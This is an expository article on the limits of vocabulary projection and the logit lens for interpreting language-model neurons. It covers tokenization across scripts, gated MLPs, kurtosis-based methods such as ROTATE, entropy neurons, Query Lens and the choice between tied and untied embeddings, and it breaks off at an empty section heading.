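# Limits of vocabulary projection for interpreting neurons across scripts and tokenizers

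## Reading a neuron through the model's vocabulary

Vocabulary projection is a method for interpreting the vectors inside a language model. The model represents text as vectors, which are ordered lists of several thousand numbers that people can't interpret by reading them. To produce its output, the model uses a matrix that converts vectors into scores for words and pieces of words. Vocabulary projection applies the same matrix to a vector from elsewhere in the model, such as a neuron's weights, and lists the vocabulary entries with the highest scores. If the list begins "coffee, tea, soda", an analyst will probably conclude that the neuron has something to do with drinks.

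The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. It is popular partly because it requires only one matrix multiplication, with no labelled data or extra training. The researchers who introduced it worked with models of English text, where a common word is usually a single entry in the vocabulary. Models often split a Hindi or Russian word into several fragments, and a list of high-scoring fragments is harder to interpret.

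### From text to vectors

Before a language model can process a text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens. A token is a unit of the model's fixed vocabulary, which may be a word, part of a word, a character or a single byte. Many models get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding, which starts with the 256 possible bytes as its units. It finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a large sample of text, adds the merged pair to the vocabulary, and repeats. In an English sample, "t" and "h" merge early, and "th" and "e" merge soon after. After tens of thousands of merges, frequent words have their own tokens (often including the preceding space), while rare words are still split into several. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 50,257 tokens: the 256 bytes, 50,000 merges and one marker for the end of a text.

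Starting from bytes matters for scripts (writing systems) other than Latin. In UTF-8, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic letter two, and a character of Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, three. The tokenizer merges the most frequent sequences first, so a script that is rare in the sample gets few merges. The tokenizer then falls back on byte tokens, which stand for one or a few bytes of a character and have no meaning alone.

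The model first looks up each token in the embedding matrix, a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each row is a vector whose length, usually written d, stays the same throughout the model.

### The residual stream and the MLP layer

This first vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. A layer of a transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and the MLP, short for multilayer perceptron and also known as the feed-forward layer, transforms each position separately. Neither part overwrites the stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write out what follows from this:

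state after a layer = embedding + all attention outputs so far + all MLP outputs so far

The equation leaves out the normalization steps between layers. For a fixed input, these steps are little more than a rescaling, and Barez and colleagues fold the rest into neighbouring weights. Because the stream is a sum, an analyst can study one term alone.

The MLP's output is itself a sum, with one term for each of its n neurons (and a constant, omitted here):

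MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

Here x is the incoming state, and mᵢ is the activation of neuron i, which changes with the input. The neuron's value vector vᵢ consists of its output weights, which stay fixed after training. The neuron can therefore write only along the direction of vᵢ, and mᵢ sets the scale and sign of what it writes.

In the plain MLP, the activation comes from a single comparison between the state and the neuron's input weights kᵢ:

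mᵢ = f(kᵢ · x)

The dot stands for the dot product, in which one multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds up the results. The function f is a simple nonlinearity. ReLU, for instance, replaces negative numbers with zero. Many recent models use a gated MLP instead, in which each neuron has a second set of input weights gᵢ:

mᵢ = f(gᵢ · x) × (kᵢ · x)

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, therefore describe a gated neuron by three vectors, two for input and one for output. The value vector plays the same part as before, but the activation differs because ReLU never returns a negative number, while the second factor in the gated formula can take either sign. A gated neuron may add its value vector on one input and subtract it on another, so a reading of the neuron has to allow for both.

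### The output matrix and the two formulas

After the last layer, the model normalizes the final state and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, U, which holds one vector per token. Each dot product is a score, or logit, for one token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. In models with tied embeddings, such as Google's Gemma 2, the embedding and unembedding matrices share the same weights, while other models learn the two matrices separately.

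The final normalization rescales the state to a standard size, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, γ. LayerNorm, a common version, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates first and adds a constant at the end, while RMSNorm, another version, does neither. Skipping the normalization is risky because the gains can be large. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports stored gain weights from about −1.10 to 81.50 in a Gemma 2 model, which adds 1 to each before use. Some coordinates therefore count more than eighty times as much as they would without the gain, and the paper calls a projection that omits it the incorrect lens.

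For a hidden state h, the projection repeats what the model does at its last layer. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, define the logit lens in this way:

logits(h) = U · norm(h)

The result is a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax of these logits gives the prediction the model would make if its remaining layers did nothing.

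For a bare value vector v, there is no input and hence no state to bring to standard size. That does little harm, because dividing by the size of the state would shrink all scores by the same positive factor and leave their order intact. The gain does affect the order, so it stays:

scores(v) = U · (γ ⊙ v)

The symbol ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, use this formula after subtracting the mean of v, because their main models apply LayerNorm. They record the sixteen highest-scoring tokens as promoted and the sixteen lowest as suppressed. Avrahamy and colleagues instead define the projection as the product of the weight vector and the unembedding matrix, without a gain. Two published token lists for the same neuron may therefore differ because the projection was defined differently.

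### An example by hand

Suppose a model has vectors of length two, a vocabulary of five tokens, and gains equal to 1. One of its neurons has the value vector v = (2, −1). The score of "tea", whose unembedding vector is (2, 1), is 2 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 3. The same calculation gives the other scores, and the last two columns show each score multiplied by activations of +0.5 and −0.5.

| Token | Unembedding vector | Score of v | Change in logit at m = +0.5 | Change in logit at m = −0.5 |
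|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | (2, 0) | 4 | +2 | −2 |
| tea | (2, 1) | 3 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| the | (0, 0.5) | −0.5 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| snow | (−1, 2) | −4 | −2 | +2 |
| ice | (−2, 1) | −5 | −2.5 | +2.5 |

When the neuron's activation is positive, the top tokens are "coffee" and "tea", so an analyst would call it a hot-drinks neuron. When the activation is negative, the ranking reverses, the top tokens are "ice" and "snow", and the same weights look like a cold-weather neuron. Changing the size of a positive activation changes the tokens' scores but not their ranking, so an analyst can rank the tokens without running the model.

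The token at the top of a neuron's list may not be the one the model predicts, because the logits also depend on what is already in the residual stream. Suppose the stream holds the state (0, 1) before the neuron acts, and ignore the rescaling in the final normalization. The logits are then 2 for "snow", 1 for "tea" and for "ice", 0.5 for "the" and 0 for "coffee". At an activation of +0.5, the neuron adds (1, −0.5), which moves the state to (1, 0.5). This raises the logit for "coffee", the neuron's top token, by 2 and the logit for "tea" by 1.5. But "tea" started 1 higher, so it now leads with 2.5 and "coffee" follows with 2. The probability of "tea" rises from 18% to 55%, and that of "coffee" from 6% to 33%.

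A different gain can reorder the list. With γ = (0.25, 1), the neuron's effective vector becomes (0.5, −1), and the scores are 1 for "coffee", 0 for "tea", −0.5 for "the", −2 for "ice" and −2.5 for "snow". The top of the list stays the same, but "snow" and "ice" swap places at the bottom, so a reading for negative activations would now begin with "snow".

### Origins, 2020 to 2022

The logit lens first appeared in a blog post, *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020), which applied GPT-2's output step to the states between its layers. The post used the largest version of the model, which has 48 layers and vectors of length 1,600. The results made sense more often than one might expect. Very early layers sometimes yielded nonsense, somewhat later ones gave words of the right grammatical type, and the model's eventual answer was often near the top of the ranking well before the last layer.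 After "GPT-3, an aut", the lens showed "oreceptor" at first and the correct "oregressive" in later layers. Both are word fragments, which an English reader completes without noticing.

nostalgebraist also explained why the trick might have failed. Each layer could rotate the vector in some arbitrary way before working on it. The model would compute exactly the same thing, and the output matrix would produce gibberish from every state but the last. Two features of training work against this. Since each layer only adds to the stream, keeping the same coordinates from layer to layer is the easy option, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few large ones. This is an argument that a shared coordinate system is likely, which falls short of showing that any particular model has one.

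A group around Mor Geva applied vocabulary projection to neurons. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed that a neuron's input weights act as a key, which matches a pattern in the preceding text, and its output weights act as the value stored under that key. They studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. Graduate students read the 25 passages that most strongly activated each of 160 randomly chosen keys and found at least one recurring pattern for every key.

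Geva and colleagues tested the values by multiplying each value vector with the output matrix, taking the top token, and checking whether it matched the word following the passage that activated the neuron most. In the first ten layers it almost never did. From layer 11 the rate climbed quickly to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for random guessing from a vocabulary of some 270,000 tokens. In one of the clearest cases, a neuron in layer 15 had "each" as its top token, and "each" was also the next word in 68% of the fifty passages that activated it most. The test assumes that all layers work in the same embedding space, which the paper itself calls naïve.

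Two years later, in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) argued more broadly that value vectors stand for general concepts and do more than favour one next word. They split a neuron's effect on a token into a static score, the dot product of the token's output vector with the value vector, and a dynamic coefficient, the activation. Because softmax exponentiates, the neuron multiplies the token's unnormalized probability by e raised to the product of the score and the activation. In the worked example, the factor for "coffee" is e², or about 7.4.

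Annotators looked for patterns among the thirty top tokens of sampled value vectors, counting a pattern only if at least four tokens shared it. In the Wikipedia model, 55.1% of the top tokens fit a pattern, compared with 36.7% in GPT-2. One GPT-2 vector's top tokens included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". As a control, the annotators also examined lists from random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones, for which the shares were 22.7% and 16%. The gap suggests that the projection picks up something real, although people also find some patterns in random lists.

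### Uses in 2026

Researchers still read neurons this way, usually with additional steps. Avrahamy and colleagues observe that many neurons mix several concepts. They rotate a neuron's weight vector until its scores concentrate on a few tokens, then repeat this to find more such directions. A language model then describes each direction from its top fifty tokens and texts that activate it strongly. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) returns to the earlier view of neurons as memories and compares them with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's states into many rarely active directions. These directions can also be projected onto the vocabulary. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, list autoencoder features as objects for vocabulary projection, along with residual states, attention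 outputs and neurons.

Other work projects directions that represent a contrast. *SV-Detect* (2026) computes vectors that separate machine-written from human-written text, then reads the top of the token ranking for the machine side and the bottom for the human side. On one dataset, the human end contained closing punctuation, the pound sign and fragments such as "itially". The paper describes readings at any single layer as noisy and relies only on patterns that recur across layers.

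Auditors use the logit lens to look for behaviours that a model does not disclose. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), the German-cities test case produced 12 relevant tokens among the top 100 at layer 32, including "Deutschland" and "GmbH". Chinese, Japanese and German terms were so common in the top-100 lists that the scoring had to include translations of each behaviour's key words. An auditor who searched only for English words would have missed some of the relevant tokens.

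*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability tools for non-experts, presents the logit lens as a heatmap of top tokens by layer and position. It warns that a top token at one layer may disappear at later layers, and that information the model relies on may never appear among the top tokens.

### Interventions and Patchscopes

A vocabulary reading is correlational, as Rai and colleagues point out. Researchers who want to know what a vector does in the model therefore combine it with other methods.

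Activation patching replaces an internal state in one run of the model with the state from another run and measures the change in output. For example, if the prompt is "The capital city of France is" and patching in a state from the same prompt about Italy shifts the model's answer from "Paris" towards "Rome", that state carries information about the country.

Ablation removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. A large change in the output suggests that the model needed the component for the task.

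Patchscopes inserts a hidden vector into a different prompt, and the model generates text from it. Barez and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt that repeats items ("cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?"). The vector replaces the hidden state at the question mark, and the model's continuation is the interpretation of the vector.

### What a reading assumes

Using a list of tokens to infer what a neuron does, such as "this neuron promotes drinks", requires six assumptions that the calculation does not test.

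1. The top tokens summarize the vector. A list of thirty or fifty tokens stands in for a score on every entry in the vocabulary, of which Gemma 2 has 256,000.

2. The unembedding matrix is the right dictionary at that layer. In an untied model, training fits this matrix to final states alone, so its use on earlier states or on weights relies on the layers sharing one coordinate system.

3. Tokens name concepts. "Coffee" does, but "oregressive" is only the remainder of a word, and a concept whose name takes several tokens has no single entry that could appear on the list.

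4. Tokens name concepts equally well in every script. A neuron that promotes the Hindi word for tea can show up as clearly as one that promotes "tea" only if the vocabulary contains tokens that a reader of Hindi would recognize.

5. The language of the tokens is the language of the representation. Zhang and colleagues make this inference when they take English tokens in the middle layers of multilingual models as confirmation that English serves as an internal pivot for reasoning.

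6. The model uses what the tokens name. The projection shows what the output matrix would make of a vector if nothing came in between, whereas in the model later layers may cancel the vector's effect on the output or respond to aspects of it that no token expresses.

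## What a list of top tokens says about a neuron

A vocabulary reading assumes that a few dozen top tokens summarize a neuron's value vector. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) explicitly makes a similar assumption about sparse autoencoders, that a feature's twenty top tokens faithfully explain its role. Such a list covers only the output weights, and only their extreme scores.

### Promoted tokens and activating inputs

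The tokens that a neuron promotes and the inputs that activate it can concern different concepts. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to "Ireland" and writes "Dublin". An analyst who has only the output list can't tell whether the neuron responds to Ireland, capital cities or James Joyce's novels.

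In *Query Lens*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026) measured the overlap between the tokens that sparse-autoencoder features promote and the tokens that activate them, using four small models. For each feature, they collected at least twenty activating sentences and noted the most strongly activating token in each. The top 25 tokens of the feature's output vector included between 1% and 12% of these activating tokens, depending on the model. If neurons behave similarly, the list of tokens a neuron promotes is a poor guide to the texts that activate it.

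Gerstner and Schütze compare a neuron's input and output weights by their cosine, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In twelve models, they found many neurons that write along a direction they also respond to. Enrichment neurons, which add more of that direction, dominate the early-middle layers, while later layers tend towards depletion neurons, which remove it. Depletion neurons are easy to misread from their top tokens. If a neuron in a plain MLP responds to a state that predicts "review" and subtracts that direction, "review" will be at the bottom of the neuron's list, and the top may contain nothing related to it.

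In a gated MLP, the activation, f(g · x) × (k · x), can also change sign. Here g is the gate vector, k is the neuron's other input vector, and f is usually Swish or GELU, which resemble ReLU but dip below zero for slightly negative inputs (Swish of −1 is about −0.27). The possible cases are as follows:

| g · x | k · x | Activation | Tokens that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| strongly positive | positive | positive | top of the list |
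| strongly positive | negative | negative | bottom of the list |
| slightly negative | positive | weakly negative | bottom of the list, a little |
| slightly negative | negative | weakly positive | top of the list, a little |
| strongly negative | either | near zero | neither end |

Gerstner and Schütze also point out that reversing the signs of both k and the value vector leaves a gated neuron's behavior unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel, but reverses its token list. The value vector alone therefore doesn't determine which end of the list the neuron promotes. An analyst needs k, or a sample of activations, to know which end applies to which inputs.

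### Several concepts in one vector

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to or promote several unrelated concepts. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving the concepts nearly perpendicular directions, so each neuron helps represent several. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes neurons in Llama-3.1-8B with up to three separate meanings each.

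Mixing concepts in a value vector distorts the list because each token's scores for those concepts add up. Suppose a value vector is the sum of a drinks direction and a law direction. "Coffee" scores 5 on drinks and 0 on law, "court" scores 0 and 5, and "bar", which has a meaning in both fields, scores 3 and 3. "Bar" then tops the neuron's list with 6, although it ranks first on neither direction alone. With more concepts, the top tokens can be ones that match many concepts slightly but none well.

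Tokens also don't match concepts one to one. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) argues that they are too coarse to separate the senses of one token and too fine to show structure shared by several tokens. A reader who sees "bar" on a list can't tell which sense is relevant, while "ride", "Ride", "riding" and "rides" take up four places for one idea.

### Vocabulary kurtosis

If a neuron promotes a single concept, a small group of tokens should score far above the rest. Avrahamy and colleagues measure this with the kurtosis of the neuron's scores across the vocabulary:

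Kurt(z) = average over all tokens of ((zᵢ − μ) / σ)⁴ − 3

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores. The fourth power makes the average depend heavily on the few tokens furthest from the mean. For a bell curve the average is exactly 3, so subtracting 3 gives it a kurtosis of zero.

If the scores of 10,000 tokens follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, their kurtosis is 0. If twenty of the tokens score 10 instead, the kurtosis rises to about 12.9. If the twenty tokens' total squared score is spread evenly over a hundred tokens from five concepts, each scores about 4.5 and the kurtosis is only about 1.8. A value vector of a given length usually promotes each concept less strongly when it promotes more of them, so single-concept neurons tend to have higher kurtosis.

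The formula gives the same result for twenty unrelated tokens as for twenty related ones with the same scores. Before Avrahamy and colleagues excluded undertrained tokens, whose vectors can have extreme lengths, these tokens produced high kurtosis that didn't reflect any concept.

As evidence for the measure, the paper uses concept vectors, which Hong and colleagues found in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B in 2025. These are MLP neurons whose vocabulary projections each show one coherent concept. The median concept vector had a higher kurtosis than 90% of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers in Llama, and 95% in OLMo. The comparison is partly circular because these neurons are defined in part by their coherent projections. Ablation provides more independent support for the concept vectors, since it impaired the models' ability to produce knowledge about the corresponding concepts. However,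 high kurtosis in single-concept neurons doesn't imply that every neuron with high kurtosis has a single concept.

Training produces this pattern. In OLMo-2-7B, the median kurtosis of value vectors was near zero at the start, rose sharply early in training, and ended up highest in the middle and final layers. *DV-Lens* (2026), which reads directions from several kinds of model weights, found that their kurtosis was on average 2.55 higher than that of random directions of matching size across eight models. Some of the token lists still consisted mostly of fragments, so above-chance kurtosis doesn't guarantee a readable list.

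### How ROTATE separates the concepts

Avrahamy and colleagues built their method, ROTATE, on this measure. Starting from a neuron's weight vector w, it searches for related directions with higher kurtosis, which the paper calls vocabulary channels. For each candidate v, with token scores z, it computes a loss and tries to make it as small as possible:

L = −λ · log(1 + Kurt(z)) + 1 − cos(v, w)

The loss falls as the kurtosis of v rises and grows as v turns away from w, with the constant λ setting the balance between the two. In the team's trials, λ = 0.5 gave fairly distinct channels that together accounted for 63% of the length of w. With λ = 0.1, the channels accounted for 86% but overlapped more.

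ROTATE generates candidates by reflecting w in a mirror that passes through the origin. The mirror is perpendicular to a vector h, which starts out random:

v = w − 2 · (w · h) / (h · h) · h

The reflection changes the direction of w and keeps its length. Take w = (2, −1), the value vector from the coffee-and-tea example, and h = (1, 1). Then w · h is 1 and h · h is 2, so the reflected vector is v = (2, −1) − (1, 1) = (1, −2). The cosine between v and w is 0.8, which adds 0.2 to the loss. Gradient descent then adjusts h in small steps until the loss stops falling, up to a limit of 3,000 steps.

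The method uses a single reflection, which isn't a rotation despite the method's name. This makes no practical difference, because a reflection can take w to any vector of the same length. Two reflections in a row make a rotation, and using them gave nearly the same results.

Repeating the search from new random starts mostly finds the same channel again. In a trial on 50 gate vectors in Gemma, twenty repetitions accounted for only 19% of the length of w on average. ROTATE therefore masks tokens between runs. After finding a channel, it zeroes the score of every token whose score is more than a set number of standard deviations from the mean (four in the best setting). The score stays at zero in later runs, so their kurtosis has to come from other tokens. With masking, twenty channels accounted for 78%.

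The full procedure extracts fifty channels per weight vector w, and different random starts lead to similar sets. Together the channels reconstruct w with a cosine above 0.95. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the loss pulls every channel towards w. Fifty vectors that each had a cosine of only 0.4 with w, and were otherwise random, would also have a sum with a cosine of about 0.95 with w.

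### Tests on Llama and Gemma

Avrahamy and colleagues tested ROTATE on 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. Their input-side tests use the gate vector g and start from a language model's description of each channel.

For the faithfulness test, a language model wrote 40 sentences that matched the description and 40 unrelated ones. A channel passed if the matching sentences activated the neuron significantly more than the unrelated ones. For the completeness test, a judge model received a text that strongly activated the neuron and had to pick the correct description from five. The correct one described the neuron's channel that best aligned with the text, and the other four came from different neurons. For sparse autoencoders, the table gives the better of two variants.

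| Layer | Faithfulness: ROTATE | Sparse autoencoder | Random | Completeness: ROTATE | Sparse autoencoder | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 18 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 55% | 44% | 20% |
| Llama, 22 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 49% | 41% | 20% |
| Gemma, 4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 55% | 42% | 20% |
| Gemma, 18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 60% | 49% | 20% |

ROTATE did better than the autoencoders in every layer, though more than half of its channels in Gemma failed the faithfulness test.

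The most relevant comparison for top-token lists divides the raw projection of the gate vector into channels. The top fifty tokens form one channel, the next fifty form another, and so on. These channels are described and tested in the same way as ROTATE's. On 20 Gemma neurons, ten from each of two layers, the raw lists had a faithfulness of 0.10 and a completeness of 4%, where guessing would give a completeness of 20%. For completeness to be that far below chance, the judge must usually have preferred another neuron's description.

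This is a bad result for raw lists, but it comes from one small sample in one model. It also concerns gate vectors, while most vocabulary readings concern value vectors. The scores cover the whole series of lists, including tokens far down the ranking, so the first list, the one an analyst would read, may do better than the average.

Combining raw token lists with activating texts gave mixed results. On 20 Llama neurons, the team compared descriptions based on texts alone with descriptions that also used the raw top tokens. With the tokens added, the win rate rose from 57.5% to 67.5% for positive activations but fell from 61.8% to 47.1% for negative ones. The tokens may not be the only cause, because the descriptions that used them also treated positive and negative activations separately.

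ROTATE's channels contain very different tokens from the raw lists. For 20 gate vectors in Gemma, 97.1% of the channels' top tokens lay outside the top 200 of the raw projection. Their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000, close to the 128,000 expected for randomly chosen tokens. An analyst therefore couldn't find them by reading a little further down the raw list. This fits the claim that the raw list hides a neuron's concepts, but it would also happen if the channels had little to do with the neuron. Telling which explanation is right requires testing the neuron's behaviour.

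In one such test, Avrahamy and colleagues removed a channel from the gate vector and remeasured the activation. Removing the channel that best aligned with a text brought the activation close to zero, while removing a different one left it nearly unchanged. This result follows partly from the set-up, since the best-aligned channel is by definition the one most present in the state. The faithfulness test is stronger evidence because it uses newly written sentences.

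The paper also merged the channel descriptions into one description per neuron and compared these with descriptions based on activating texts. On texts that activated the neuron moderately, a judge model chose ROTATE's description over the strongest text-based method's in 63% to 69% of comparisons. But the judge's instructions were to favour a description if any one of its themes fit the text, and not to penalize extra themes. That helps ROTATE, whose descriptions can list ten themes or more.

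### Neuron 9005

Neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it shows how channels and gating work together. It activates positively on technical text about signs and comparisons, such as a line of code with several minus signs (+2.76), and negatively on phrases about delay, such as "it wasn't until 1817" (−4.53).

The input channels explain both signs of the activation. On the code, a gate channel with the tokens "negative" and "Negative" switches the neuron on, and k · x is +1.76, so the activation is positive. On the phrase about 1817, a gate channel with the token "until" switches it on, but k · x is −2.25, so the activation is negative. The sizes fit less well, since the paper's two factors for the code, 2.16 and 1.76, multiply to 3.8 rather than 2.76.

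The paper uses skewness to decide which activations promote a channel of the value vector. Skewness is an average like kurtosis, but it uses the third power instead of the fourth, and nothing is subtracted from the average. It is positive when the extreme scores are mostly high and negative when they are mostly low. A channel with negative skewness has its meaningful tokens at the bottom of its list, and a negative activation promotes them.

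| Activation | Tokens it promotes | Skewness of the channel |
|---|---|---|
| positive | closing brackets in code | +8.7 |
| positive | dashes | +6.3 |
| positive | negative, positive | +4.6 |
| negative | until, Till, hasta, jusqu | −4.2 |
| negative | wait, waiting, waited | −4.2 |
| negative | wasn't, weren't, didn't | −4.1 |

An analyst who assumed that the neuron only adds its value vector would miss the second half of the table, including the tokens that match the neuron's strongest example.

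To test the output side, the team inserted value vectors into the Patchscopes prompt that asks the model to repeat an item, and measured the share of generated tokens that were among a channel's top fifty. Removing the "wasn't" channel of neuron 9005 reduced that channel's share from about 18% to 2%. Across the four layers, removing a channel reduced its share by 87% to 90% on average. Removing a different channel of the same neuron raised the original channel's share by 14% to 24%, with wide variation.

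This test is less independent than the input-side ones, because it counts tokens from the same projection that defined the channel. Removing a direction from a vector automatically lowers the vector's scores for the tokens that rank highest along that direction. Gemma also has tied embeddings, so an inserted vector that resembles the embedding of "wasn't" is likely to make the model write "wasn't". The team also multiplied the value vectors by up to 400 to match the length of ordinary embeddings. The test shows that one can remove the channels separately, but it provides little evidence of which tokens the neuron promotes when it acts at layer 18 on ordinary text.

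Nearly all of this evidence is in English. The activating texts came from two million tokens of the Pile, a mostly English collection with a lot of code. The "until" channel contains the Spanish "hasta" and "jusqu", the beginning of the French "jusqu'à", but both are in Latin script. The experiments don't show whether ROTATE would find a concept whose Devanagari spelling the tokenizer splits into fragments. It might not, because kurtosis is high when a few tokens have extreme scores, which favours concepts that have their own tokens.

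### Neurons that regulate confidence

Some neurons affect the output without favouring any particular tokens. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes entropy neurons, which are in the last layer and change how confident the model is in its prediction. These neurons have unusually long value vectors, but projecting these vectors onto the vocabulary gives nearly the same score to every token.

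States in GPT-2 Small have 768 dimensions, and the unembedding matrix shrinks about a dozen directions in that space almost to zero. Entropy neurons write almost entirely along these directions, which lengthens the final state with little direct effect on the logits. The final normalization then divides the state by its size, which shrinks all the logits together. If three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, their probabilities are 87%, 12% and 2%. Halving the logits keeps the tokens in the same order but makes the model less certain, with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%.

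To confirm this, Stolfo and colleagues set each neuron's activation to its average, once while letting the normalization scale change and once while holding it fixed. Fixing the scale made no significant difference for 100 random neurons, but it removed a large part of the effect for six entropy neurons. The team found entropy neurons in models from several families, with up to 7 billion parameters.

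A token list doesn't reveal this mechanism, because even nearly equal scores can be ranked. Kurtosis doesn't reveal it either, because it divides by the standard deviation and so ignores how small the differences are. Stolfo and colleagues found the neurons by looking for value vectors with a large norm whose scores vary very little after adjusting for that norm.

They also discovered token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. One in the model Pythia 410M promotes rare tokens and suppresses common ones. Its top tokens would probably look unrelated, although its effect follows a simple rule across the whole vocabulary. Avrahamy and colleagues exclude confidence regulation from the scope of ROTATE. They also exclude positional neurons, which Voita and colleagues described in 2024 and which respond to a token's position in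 the text.

### Effects that pass through later layers

The projection can be accurate, but it covers only a neuron's direct effect, in which the value vector travels unchanged along the residual stream to the output matrix. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compared the projections of three neurons in MLP 10, near the end of the model, with the effects of an intervention that changed only their direct path to the logits. The projections and the effects were essentially identical except in magnitude. This supports the projection for late neurons, but the intervention did not test effects through later layers.

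Lee and colleagues include these indirect effects in Query Lens. For each later attention or MLP block, they calculate a matrix J, which describes how the block's output responds to a small change in its input. With two later blocks, the vector that reaches the output is:

(I + J₂)(I + J₁)v = v + J₁v + J₂v + J₂J₁v

The identity matrix I leaves a vector unchanged. The plain projection keeps only the first term, v. The next two terms are the two blocks' responses to v, and the last is the second block's response to the first block's response. Query Lens multiplies the whole sum by the unembedding matrix. It is an approximation for small changes, and the blocks' matrices depend on the text the model is processing.

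To test the lists, Lee and colleagues increased a feature's activation after 100 neutral openings such as "Findings show that" and recorded the 25 tokens that rose most in the next-token ranking. They counted how many of these appeared in each method's top 25.

| Model | Plain projection | Query Lens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12.6% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3-270M | 6.1% | 10.6% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 7.8% | 9.3% |
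| Qwen-3-1.7B | 8.3% | 9.4% |

The plain list therefore contained between one and a half and three of the 25 tokens on average, and Query Lens added at most about one more. The measure probably understates both methods, because a token that already ranks near the top can't climb much further even if its logit rises a lot. The percentages may not carry over to MLP neurons, since the test used sparse-autoencoder features in small models. The advantage of Query Lens grew with distance from the output, which is expected if indirect effects are larger when there are more layers in between.

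Later layers may also respond to different parts of the same vector. Lee and colleagues fitted simplified maps from features to the responses of later layers in GPT-2 Small. Maps to the same later layer relied on similar directions even when they started from different layers, while maps to different later layers overlapped little. A direction that has little effect through the output matrix could therefore still affect an intermediate layer.

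The correction sometimes turns an unreadable list into a clear one. For a GPT-2 feature in an early layer, the plain projection gave "resil", "soDeliveryDate" and a row of angle brackets, while Query Lens gave "forestry", "deforestation" and "forests". Lee and colleagues apply the same idea to the inputs that activate a feature, using the embedding matrix instead of the unembedding matrix. For one feature in Gemma-3-1B, the plain input list mixed fragments from several scripts, while the corrected list contained words for "bank" in English, Russian, Hindi, Chinese and Korean.

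## Choosing between the embedding and the unembedding matrix

Query Lens (Lee et al.) projects a feature's inputs onto the embedding matrix and its outputs onto the unembedding matrix. In a model with tied embeddings, these are the same matrix, so there is no choice to make. In an untied model, each token has one vector as input and another as output, so projecting the same neuron onto the two matrices can produce different token lists.

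Developers tie the matrices mainly to save parameters. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two matrices make up 73.4% of the weights in the 70-million-parameter version of Pythia but only 9.2% in the 2.8-billion-parameter version. Small models therefore tend to be tied and large ones untied, sometimes within the same family. Qwen3 models are tied up to 4 billion parameters and untied from 8 billion. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 as tied, and DeepSeek-V3-Base, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 as untied. Much of the evidence about neurons comes from GPT-2 and Gemma, which are tied, and it may not carry over to larger models.

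### How far apart the two matrices are

Lopardo and colleagues compared each token's input row with its output row in an untied version of OLMo-1B. The average cosine similarity was 0.012, so the two rows are nearly perpendicular, and a token's score for a given neuron under one matrix poorly predicts its score under the other. When they fitted a linear map from the input rows to the output rows, the average rose to 0.574, which suggests that the matrices share some structure in different coordinates. Part of the rise comes from the fitting itself, since a map fitted to two unrelated matrices of this size would reach about 0.2 on the rows used to fit it.

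The team also examined whether a tied matrix is more like an untied model's input matrix or its output matrix. After alignment with a fitted map, the matrix of a tied OLMo-1B had a cosine of 0.719 with the untied model's output matrix and 0.525 with its input matrix. For the tied GPT-Neo and the untied Pythia, the cosines were 0.637 and 0.507. A likely cause is that the output side learns faster. During the first 1,000 training steps, about 70% of the gradient (the signal used to update the weights) came from the output side. Multiplying the input-side gradient by five moved the tied matrix towards the input matrix, as expected, but after 10,000 steps the cosine had changed only from 0.216 to 0.222. Each comparison uses single training runs, and the two OLMo runs used different versions of the training data.

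### The two ends of the residual stream

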